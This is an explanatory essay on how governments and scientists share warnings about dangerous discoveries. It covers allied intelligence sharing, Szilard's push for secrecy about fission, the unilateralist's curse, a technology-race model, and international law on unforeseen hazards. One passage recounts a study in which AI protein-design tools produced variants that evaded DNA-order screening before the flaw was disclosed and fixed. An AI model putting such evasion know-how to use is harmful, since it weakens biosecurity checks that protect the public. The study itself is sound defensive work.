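A warning lets others act on a danger that somebody has recognised. It can stop a second laboratory from repeating an accident, or give a government time to prepare a defence. But a hostile reader can learn from it what to try, and even a friendly one may want the weapon, as the United States did after Britain told it about the V-series nerve agents. Governments have to weigh these benefits and risks when they share intelligence, meaning secret or sensitive information about threats, with each other or with international bodies.

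### Sharing between allies

Governments share most intelligence with one other government at a time, or with a small alliance whose members have agreed how to protect it. They usually share it under originator control, which means that the government that supplied a report decides who else may see it. If France gives Britain a report, British officials may not show it to the Americans unless France agrees. Without this rule, a government would have to trust every later reader as well as the first, and would share less.

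Originator control suits a report about a tank factory better than one about an unexpected scientific danger. The official who receives the scientific report may not understand it, and the virologist who would understand it may work in a third country or lack security clearance. Facts that are meaningful only in combination may also stay separate, because each owner must give permission before anyone can compare them.

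Allied sharing can work well when the subject is familiar. From 1960 the United States worked with the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany to keep gas centrifuges secret. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, broke the secrecy by taking the technology home. *Maintain Impediments*, a paper on the Carter administration's response, describes how Washington learned of this in stages. With crucial help from French and British intelligence, American officials heard first of Pakistani "shopping expeditions" for sensitive equipment, then of a secret plant at Kahuta, and eventually of Khan's part in it.

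The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* shows that by November 1978 American officials knew Pakistan was buying centrifuge technology and were drafting proposals to hinder it. In January 1979 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan "may soon acquire all the essential components" for a plant. A list of purchases was enough to alarm these officials because they knew what a centrifuge was for.

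### Why states withhold what they know

The American government did not publish its evidence about Pakistan in 1978, although officials recognised in internal debates that publicity would help other countries to act together. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) uses the case to illustrate a "disclosure dilemma". A government that catches another state breaking a rule gains something by proving it, such as support for sanctions. But the proof may also reveal how the government obtained its information, and the people it is watching will then change their behaviour. The dilemma exists only when both the gain and the loss are real. For example, a government loses little by revealing its satellite surveillance to a state that cannot afford to move its nuclear plant underground.

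Disclosing intelligence can cause severe losses. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who sent people back to destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. In 1962, the United States won a great deal of diplomatic support by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but a CIA memorandum of March 1963 complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

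Carnegie and Carson find the two obvious ways round the problem inadequate. A government can publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, but other countries must then take its word, and it usually has a stake in the matter. It can also share the details with only its closest allies, but these are seldom the countries it has to persuade. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret reactor, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

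Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can help if it can keep secrets. A government gives its evidence to a few members of the organization's staff, who store it securely, check it against other sources, and publish a conclusion without details that would reveal where the evidence came from. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such rules. American officials, who had long resisted handing over classified evidence, then provided information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some procedure for confidential material.

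The most direct test of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) combined new data on the intelligence governments had disclosed to the IAEA with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

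The increase in sharing fits the theory well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because fewer states may have been building them or states may have been hiding them better. However, more intelligence should have uncovered more suspicious sites, so the fall is some evidence of deterrence. The timing also makes it hard for this kind of analysis to separate the effects of better secrecy from those of other changes in the same years, including the end of the Cold War. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes, the agency began to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency's inspectors.

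Sharing intelligence with the IAEA also has drawbacks. Governments can choose which violations to report, so the states with the best spies influence whom the agency investigates. In 2012 somebody leaked a graph from the IAEA's evidence to the Associated Press, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that careless handling of such material would seriously damage the agency's technical and political credibility. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) accepts that sharing creates risks for both the spies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to checking whether parties keep an agreement.

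Publicising a violation may do harm even when it exposes no source. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that it can weaken the rule that was broken, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and the cheater looks more threatening to its neighbours. For example, a state that learns of a neighbour's secret bomb may want one too.

All of this research concerns states that break known rules. An accidental discovery usually breaks no rule, so a government that learns of one has nobody to accuse and less reason to speak. It may also have no source to protect, because the finding may be in an ordinary journal. The difficulty is then that the warning itself can reveal dangerous information. The IAEA can announce that a country has a hidden enrichment plant without telling anyone how to build one, but an organization that warned of an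 easy way to make a deadly virus would give away much of the secret even if it withheld the evidence.

### Szilard's dilemma

The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, faced the problem of how to warn others without spreading the danger. Bostrom uses his story to imagine a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing anything that leads towards the discovery. Few will agree unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the idea to the people best able to develop it.

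A government that tried to impose silence would face the same choice. Bostrom supposes that President Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Officials cannot defend the ban properly in court or in Congress, because they cannot publish the reason for it. Physicists who have lost their work try to guess the secret, and some guess correctly. One of them tells a colleague to impress him, or publishes because he thinks the ban is a mistake. Researchers abroad make the discovery independently. Bostrom made this example extreme on purpose. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, so the real Szilard had more time, though he met much the same resistance.

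Fission was discovered by accident. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements of similar weight. They instead found barium, which is little more than half as heavy, because the uranium nucleus had split. Their results appeared in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and several laboratories set out to check whether it did.

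In early February 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep results on fission private. He persuaded Enrico Fermi, who was sceptical, and several others in the United States to hold back their papers. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April estimated that each fission released more than three. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, since the American press had already received news of related work. His refusal ended the agreement, and the Americans published too. Before the end of April, German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of fission.

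Joliot-Curie's opposition to secrecy was defensible given what he knew, because nobody could yet tell whether a bomb was practical. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons. At 44 tons, a bomb would have been impractical, and secrecy would have slowed research on nuclear power for no benefit.

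American physicists began to conceal their results more systematically in 1940, which probably kept a useful finding from Germany. At Szilard's urging, the group at Columbia University did not publish its discovery that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a suitable material for a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

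Stopping publication also helped to reveal the secret work. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a library for reactions to a discovery he had helped to make. He found none, and saw that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in April. Soviet spies had already sent reports about the British project, so his letter was not the only reason for the Soviet bomb programme that followed.

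The episode shows why a warning's exact contents matter. Bostrom's earlier work on information hazards distinguishes several kinds. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a competent reader can work out the details. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, but someone points out which of them matter. The graphite measurement was a data hazard, and withholding it may have gained time. The idea of a chain reaction was already in print by April 1939, and nobody could withdraw it. Explaining what the four papers before the mousepox experiment implied could have created an attention hazard.

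A person who wants silence can sometimes rely on a trusted scientist's reputation instead of giving reasons. In 1939 Szilard turned to Albert Einstein, whose name could get a hearing from any government, and they wrote to Roosevelt. Officials who could not judge the physics could trust Einstein's signature. An international panel of respected scientists might similarly ask a laboratory to wait because of a new danger, and vouch for the reason without revealing it. But an official who believes the warning may want the weapon. After some delay and some nudging from Britain, Roosevelt's government responded to the letter by building the bomb.

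### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Joliot-Curie was not unusually reckless. If enough people can publish a finding, one of them is likely to judge publication safe, even when most think otherwise. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten laboratories have a finding that would do more harm than good if published. Each considers the question carefully and independently, with a 90 per cent chance of correctly deciding to stay silent. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish. If they instead voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication would be about 0.015 per cent.

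| Laboratories with the finding | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that a majority votes to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 88% | less than 0.001% |

These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all reasoned identically, the chance of publication would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. Real scientists fall somewhere between these two cases, because they read the same papers and share professional habits. If they all wrongly believed that publication was harmless, a vote would be no safer than a single decision.

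The curse also works in the other direction. If any one of ten laboratories could veto a useful warning, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the warning would have a 65 per cent chance of being blocked. Letting the most cautious person decide is therefore not a general solution. Researchers do better when they compare their judgments before anyone acts and give weight to each other's doubts, as the mousepox team did when it consulted experts and the government.

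Comparing judgments raises Szilard's dilemma again, because each person consulted learns the secret. It also requires the laboratories to know of each other, and a team that has accidentally discovered something dangerous does not know whether other teams have found it too. If no one else has, silence may keep the finding hidden for years. If many others have, one team's silence achieves little, and a careful warning may do more good than waiting for the least careful laboratory to publish.

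### Knowledge of a rival's progress

A warning about a technology also reveals that the sender has made enough progress to see the danger. Whether the warning makes the world safer depends on how a rival state responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which two states race to build a powerful new military technology, and a disaster during its introduction would harm both.

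Each state starts with a research capability, x, and chooses how much safety work to do, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The better performer is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if its rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the state minds losing.

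The results depend heavily on the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In the model, a state that leads by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 88 per cent when m is 20. Cutting safety gains a state almost nothing when decisiveness is low, because luck matters so much, but the temptation to neglect safety grows when decisiveness is high and a slightly faster state nearly always wins.

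Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The first is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that does not know its own capability is unwilling to take risks with safety. In practice, though, governments know at least something about their own laboratories.

Public knowledge has two opposite effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from rushing and the leader can afford to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety. The effect is easiest to see when the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9. The leader's safety level then equals the capability gap divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1:

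- With a gap of 0.9, the leader can be fully safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.
- With a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety falls to 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent.
- With a gap of 0.09, it falls to 0.1, and the risk is 90 per cent.

Which effect dominates depends on the decisiveness, m. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. They suggest that decisiveness is usually low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as researchers get closer to the goal.

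They also consider the case where the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own. The risk then rises in all three situations, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and so spends less on safety. This case is closer to a first-trial harm, in which any laboratory's experiment could cause the disaster whether or not its country is ahead.

The historical examples fit the model's logic but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the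 launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. Neither example shows how much the hurry reduced safety.

The model gives some support to early openness about accidental discoveries. Most of them come long before anyone knows how to turn them into a weapon, so decisiveness should be low. But in the model, both states have already entered the race and know what the prize is. It leaves out the possibility that the warning itself attracts a new competitor, as Gerhard Schrader's report on tabun attracted the German army, which had not known that it could have such a weapon. A state that wants to warn a rival therefore has reason to explain how an experiment could go wrong while saying as little as possible about how the result might be used, although the two are often hard to separate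 when a finding can be misused.

### Sharing under control

Some arrangements try to share a secret only with the people who need it. Patent secrecy is an old example. An inventor normally receives legal protection in return for publishing the invention, but many governments can order an application to stay secret if it matters for defence. In 1936, Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty so that it would not become public.

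When an inventor applied for a patent in a second country, that country's government might publish what the first had classified. In September 1960, NATO members signed an agreement in Paris to prevent this. If one member orders secrecy for a defence invention but allows a patent application abroad, any other member that receives the application must also keep it secret. The treaty applies originator control, so the government that first imposed the secrecy decides when to lift it and can forbid foreign applications altogether.

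Patent secrecy works only on inventions that somebody has already recognised as militarily important and wants to patent. An insecticide maker who does not see a compound as a potential weapon files an ordinary application, and it is then up to the official who reads it to notice the danger. Secrecy orders can also lapse or fail. In 1975, British journalists found the VX patent in a public library. The four governments began to coordinate secrecy over gas centrifuges in the same year as the NATO agreement, which kept the technology from the general public for years but not from Khan, who had worked close to it.

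A more recent arrangement dealt with a danger that its discoverers could help fix. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get round these checks, and reported the results in *Science* in October 2025. They used the tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer. The screening programs missed many of them.

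Before publishing, the researchers privately told the makers of the screening software about the problem, as computer security specialists do when they find a flaw in a widely used program, and worked with them for months to fix it. After the repairs, the software caught on average about 97 per cent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. The published paper described the problem in general terms. A separate organization, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and methods, and releases them in tiers to researchers who can show who they are and why they need them.

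This avoided much of Szilard's dilemma because the people who could fix the flaw were few, easy to identify and already interested in fixing it. The researchers could tell them everything while telling everyone else very little. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues had no such group to tell, because nobody could change the fact that uranium splits. The mousepox team was somewhere in between, since vaccine specialists could have used the details but had no quick fix to offer.

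About 3 per cent of the most worrying designs still passed the improved checks. The researchers did not make the proteins in a laboratory, so they could only predict which ones would work. The repairs protect only orders that go through the updated software, and most countries at the time let companies decide whether to screen at all.

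## Can international law prohibit a danger nobody has identified?

Where a government leaves DNA screening up to companies, a careless company can skip it. A law would make screening mandatory, and it would also bind laboratories that ignored a warning or never heard one. But its drafters would have to describe what it forbids, which is hard when nobody knows what the danger is.

Suppose a government licenses a laboratory to develop a vaccine for farmed fish. The scientists alter a fish virus that has never infected a person, and the altered virus turns out to spread easily among people and kill many of them. Nobody at the laboratory wanted a weapon or broke a rule. Treaty drafters could have tried to prevent this in four ways: listing forbidden items, banning hostile purposes, requiring care wherever harm is foreseeable, or regulating every activity with some measurable feature, such as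 a certain size.

### Lists of forbidden items

A list is the easiest kind of rule to apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has three schedules of chemicals, which help determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. A plant manager can look up a compound and see whether it is listed. Tabun and VX are on the first schedule.

A list can't include a substance until somebody knows about it. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added them to its schedules only in November 2019, more than a year and a half after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

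The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out rules for lawful activities that might harm other countries. The commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, chose not to attach a list of such activities because it expected any list to be incomplete and to become "quickly dated" as technology changed. It also thought that the danger of most activities depends on how and where people carry them out, which a list cannot capture.

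No list of dangerous viruses would have included the altered fish virus, because it did not exist until the scientists made it. Drafters could list broader classes, such as every relative of a known human pathogen. This would help when a new danger resembles an old one, but the fish virus resembled nothing that had ever harmed people.

### Bans on hostile purposes

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention does not list specific agents, and the ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers agents that nobody has discovered yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things, and counts all toxic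 chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as farming and medicine. The Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons long before the convention's members added them to its schedules of listed chemicals.

Bans of this kind cover unknown agents well, but they do little to stop peaceful researchers from discovering them. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had existed in 1936, Gerhard Schrader's search for insecticides would have been lawful, but the army's tabun programme would not. The ban would have mattered only after Schrader reported his discovery. It could still have been valuable then, because the army had not yet turned his finding into a weapon.

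The fish laboratory's legal position also changes after its discovery. Its government could justify keeping a small sample to develop a human vaccine, but it would struggle to justify keeping a tank of the virus. Other governments could argue about the quantity more objectively than about the scientists' intentions.

Drafters could go further and ban a result whatever the purpose of the research, for example by forbidding anyone to create a virus that could kill millions. The fish scientists would have sincerely promised to obey this rule and then broken it. People can follow a rule only if they can tell beforehand whether they will break it. A law that made laboratories pay for all the harm they cause, foreseeable or not, might make them more careful in general. But no laboratory could pay for a catastrophe, and the International Law Commission prefers prevention because compensation often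 cannot restore what people have lost.

### Duties to prevent foreseeable harm

A state must take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm other states, a duty known as due diligence. The duty covers lawful activities, so a peaceful purpose does not exempt an activity. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state must require prior authorization for any activity that carries a risk of significant harm abroad, and must base its decision on an assessment of that risk. The articles expressly include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take, but it is required only to make its best efforts, not to guarantee success.

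Whether any of this applies to the fish laboratory depends on what counts as a risk. According to the commission's commentary, harm does not prove there was a risk if "no properly informed observer was or could have been aware" of it at the time. But that observer need not be the scientist, so an activity can be legally risky even when the people responsible for it are unaware of the danger.

If several published papers had shown that similar changes allowed fish viruses to infect mammals, a well-read virologist would have seen the danger, and neither the laboratory nor its government could plead ignorance. If no paper or theory had suggested anything of the kind, there would legally have been no risk, and the government would not be at fault. The commentary accepts this result and adds that a state generally does not bear "the risk of unforeseeable consequences".

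Most real disputes would fall between these extremes, and the outcome would depend on how much the imaginary observer knows. The mousepox proposal might have alarmed a smallpox specialist at once but not a specialist in animal viruses. After a disaster, judges would also find the clues easier to see than anyone did beforehand.

The most useful part of the duty for unknown dangers is that a state must take measures to identify risky activities instead of waiting for risks to come to its attention. It must keep doing this as science and technology develop. The fish laboratory's government would be in a weak position if it had never asked what the altered virus might do to other species.

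The licence would not settle the matter either, because the law itself may be inadequate. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that attacked Union merchant ships. Britain later argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to change its laws when they were insufficient. The commission's commentary gives a more recent example. In 1986, the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine with chemicals, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed in due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

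However, the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". In the commentary's example, an accidental explosion at a weapons store would be a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but an army's decision to use them in war would not. The articles could therefore apply if the fish virus escaped and caused an epidemic abroad, but probably not if the laboratory published its method and a terrorist copied it. All four historical cases were findings that could be misused, so even full compliance with this kind of duty would have done little about them.

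The duty suits delayed harm much better, because it continues for as long as the activity does. According to the commentary, new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure that everyone had thought safe, and the articles may apply from then on. For example, states could hardly have foreseen the damage from chlorofluorocarbons when factories began making them, but a properly informed observer could foresee it once chemists had described the threat to the ozone layer.

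The commission's articles are not a treaty, and the International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, records no convention based on them. But much of their content restates duties that states already have under customary law, the practices that states accept as binding without a treaty. International courts have relied on the commentary when explaining those duties.

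### How much evidence is enough?

The precautionary principle lowers the amount of evidence needed before a state must act. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The declaration is not binding, and states need only apply the principle according to their capabilities.

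In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made precaution part of the due diligence required of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. These states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The judges also saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which implies that it was not yet fully part of it.

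They added that the care required changes with new knowledge and with how risky the work is. Looking for minerals generally calls for less care than mining them. By the same reasoning, a government might demand little care from the fish laboratory while it modelled the altered virus on a computer, more once it grew the virus in sealed tanks, and the most before it released a vaccine into fish farms.

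In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court for disputes between states, gave its opinion on states' duties concerning climate change. The court found that the duty to prevent harm applies to global environmental problems, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage across a border. It also said that due diligence includes assessing risks, warning other states and, if necessary, taking precautionary measures.

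The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", partly because the risk is "indisputably established". It also said that the strictness of the standard depends partly on the level of scientific knowledge. By this reasoning, ignorance of a danger lowers the standard, even though the seriousness of a possible disaster raises it.

Both opinions concern the environment, so a lawyer would need to extend them by analogy to a human epidemic. Neither is binding in itself, though both carry great authority. On a reasonable reading, what the fish laboratory's government owed would depend on what experts could have known:

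| What experts could know before the experiment | What the government would owe | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that the altered virus could infect people | A real effort to identify risky work; no breach if a proper search finds nothing | International Law Commission |
| One credible study suggests that similar changes let fish viruses infect mammals | A risk assessment and precautions, even without proof | ITLOS |
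| Experts agree that such changes make fish viruses deadly to people | Very strict supervision, and in practice probably a refusal of permission | International Court of Justice |

### Rules triggered by a measurable feature

A law can also apply to an activity because of a measurable feature, without anyone having to judge whether the activity is dangerous. Besides listing specific chemicals in its schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention generally requires a plant site to be declared if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Lawmakers have similarly written rules for AI models based on the computing power used to train them.

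The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on genetically modified organisms, defines its scope by novelty. It covers any living organism with a "novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. An exporter normally needs a country's consent before first shipping such an organism there for release into the environment. Scientific uncertainty about the possible damage "shall not prevent" the country from refusing or restricting the import.

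The altered fish virus would count as such an organism, but the protocol would not have stopped the experiment. Its approval procedure applies to shipments across borders and exempts those meant for contained use in the importing country, such as in a sealed laboratory. The fish laboratory's government would need another country's consent before exporting the vaccine for use in that country's fish farms. It would also have to notify its neighbours if it learned that the virus had escaped and was likely to do them serious harm, but people might already be dying by then.

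A stricter rule could prohibit laboratories from altering any virus without approval from outside experts. It would have covered the fish experiment without anyone having to foresee the result. It would also have covered the mousepox experiment, although the committees that examined that experiment let it proceed.

How well such a rule works depends on which feature it uses. A rule based on quantity would have missed tabun, since a single drop revealed its power. A rule based on the laboratory's containment level could also fail, because officials set containment levels according to known dangers. If they wrongly believed a fish virus was harmless, they would require only modest barriers, and the rule would exempt the laboratory. Novelty depends less on what people already know about the danger, but it is harder to measure, and almost all research is novel in some way.

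Any feature that catches unknown dangers will also catch much harmless work, but reviewing it all could still be practical. If a specialist spent two days on each of the 5,000 risky projects in the earlier example, the reviews would take 10,000 working days, or about a year of full-time work for 45 specialists. A state could afford that, but the reviews would prevent nothing if the specialists failed to recognise the danger.

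### The Large Hadron Collider in court

Courts have had to decide whether to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which critics said could destroy the Earth. The collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva, makes subatomic particles collide at very high energy. The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) built it and first switched it on in September 2008, after its safety reviewers had found no basis for concern. These court cases were easier than that of the fish laboratory in one respect, because the critics could name the disaster they feared.

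In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several American government bodies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. They claimed that CERN's collider might produce a black hole, a magnetic monopole that set off a runaway reaction, or a "strangelet" that turned the planet into exotic matter, as in Bostrom's Type-0 example. The court's ruling in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) did not depend on whether any of this was possible.

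The two men relied partly on European documents about precaution, but the judge dismissed that part of the case because the documents had no force in American law. They also relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. To decide whether the collider was such an action, the judge looked at how much of it the United States had paid for and how much control the country had over the project. The United States had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, or about 9 per cent, and had no vote on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found 10 per cent too little. The judge therefore ruled that the collider was not a major federal action and that the court lacked jurisdiction.

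The rule had a measurable trigger, so the judge could apply it without understanding particle physics. But the trigger had nothing to do with the danger. If the United States had paid for half of the collider and helped to run it, the agencies might have had to prepare a statement about the same collisions. Even then, the statute would have required them only to study the consequences before going ahead. The judge wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

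Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected his case on a different ground. To bring a claim, he had to show a credible threat of harm, and a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. He also had to show that the American government was responsible and that a ruling could help. The government did not control the collider, and he had never properly served legal papers on CERN, so a ruling in his favor would not have affected the collider's operation.

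In Germany, a woman argued that her government, as a member of CERN, had to intervene to keep the Large Hadron Collider's energy to a "harmless amount" (BreakingNews.ie, *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*). Lower courts in Cologne and Münster ruled on her case in 2008. In February 2010, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint because she had not sufficiently substantiated it. The court found that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). It also noted the overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe.

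The dispute then returned to the lower courts. After a three-hour hearing, a judge in Cologne suggested a conference to discuss the safety reports, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *German Court Calls for Collider Safety Conference* (2011), which gives the critics' side. The higher court in Münster later rejected an appeal, relying on CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. A Swiss court had also turned the woman down.

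MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) remarked that the lawsuits had failed for reasons other than science or safety. This was true of the Hawaii ruling, but less so of the German decisions, which gave scientific opinion real weight. The German judges reasonably trusted nearly unanimous experts over a claimant who could not explain her fears. Still, the safety reports came from the organization that wanted to run the experiment, and a court can do little to check such a report unless it appoints independent experts.

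*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) examines an American lawyer's view that courts must, if necessary, halt experiments like the collider. But even a bolder court would need someone to bring a case. Nobody would have sued the fish laboratory, because nobody knew there was anything to fear. Anyone who did sue would have failed, like the German woman, because they could not explain how the harm would happen. Courts are therefore poorly suited to finding unknown dangers. A licensing office can at least question scientists before they begin, without waiting for proof of a threat.

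### The price of precaution

The best argument for a strong precautionary duty is that humanity cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. Regulators usually tolerate some accidents because they learn from each one how to prevent the next. A government that waits for proof of a first-trial harm will always act too late. The fish scientists were also imposing a risk on billions of people who had no say and would gain little from a better fish vaccine.

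Even a tiny probability of killing everyone can justify precautions. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and no government would license a factory that it expected to kill that many people.

Nobody can calculate the probability of a danger that nobody has identified. A critic can propose a high figure and the laboratory a low one, and neither has any evidence. If the chance of killing all eight billion people were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be 0.008 lives, and it would be foolish to give up a useful vaccine to avoid that risk. If a mere possibility were enough to stop an experiment, anyone could stop any experiment, including safety tests, because no test can rule out every unknown effect.

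Stopping research also has unknown dangers. The fish laboratory might have discovered a technique that later saved millions of people from an epidemic. Chemists learned that chlorofluorocarbons threatened the ozone layer only because they were free to study the atmosphere. A rule against every activity with unknown dangers would therefore prohibit banning an experiment as well as conducting it.

This reply defeats the case for a duty to prohibit whatever might conceivably be catastrophic, but not the case for a duty to take precautions that impose little burden. Governments can question many laboratories, delay work at a few, and stop it only where the answers give real cause for concern. Existing law already supports this approach. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, the seabed judges required plausible indications of risk, and the International Law Commission limited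 the duties it drafted so that they would not apply to "virtually any activity".

The same limits leave the fish laboratory largely free to go ahead if a proper review finds nothing. Its government would have met its legal duty even though the experiment went on to create the virus. International law could do more to prevent this by requiring outside review of whole classes of experiment, whether or not anyone suspects a danger, but states would have to agree to the rule and enforce it on laboratories.

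## Could such law be enforced?

A rule requiring outside review of whole classes of experiment would apply mostly to laboratories that saw no danger in their work. To enforce it, governments would need to detect violators and stop or deter them with consequences. Both usually depend on offenders knowing what they are doing, but these researchers would expect no harm.

### Penalties for people who expect no harm

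Suppose a laboratory can save $100,000 by skipping a safety review, and the law imposes a $10 million fine on any laboratory whose experiment starts an epidemic. The director thinks the chance of an epidemic is one in a million. By her estimate, the expected fine is $10 ($10 million × 0.000001), so she skips the review. The fine would have to exceed $100 billion to outweigh the saving, and no laboratory could pay that. If the experiment might also kill the director, she already faces a worse penalty than any court could impose, and it does not deter her because she does not expect it to happen.

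The law could instead fine a laboratory $1 million for skipping the review, whatever happens afterwards. If auditors check one laboratory in five each year, skipping the review costs the director $200,000 on average, twice what it saves, so she has a reason to do the review even if she thinks the experiment is safe. A penalty can therefore influence people who expect no harm only if it applies to skipping a required procedure, regardless of the outcome.

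Penalties for outcomes can also discourage reporting after a discovery, because a team that would be punished for making something dangerous has a reason to keep quiet about it. Teams that followed the procedure can report such a discovery safely if they face no penalty for the result.

But although a fine can make a laboratory submit its proposal, it can't ensure that reviewers assess the proposal well. The mousepox team submitted its proposal as the rules required, so a fine for failing to submit would not have changed what happened.

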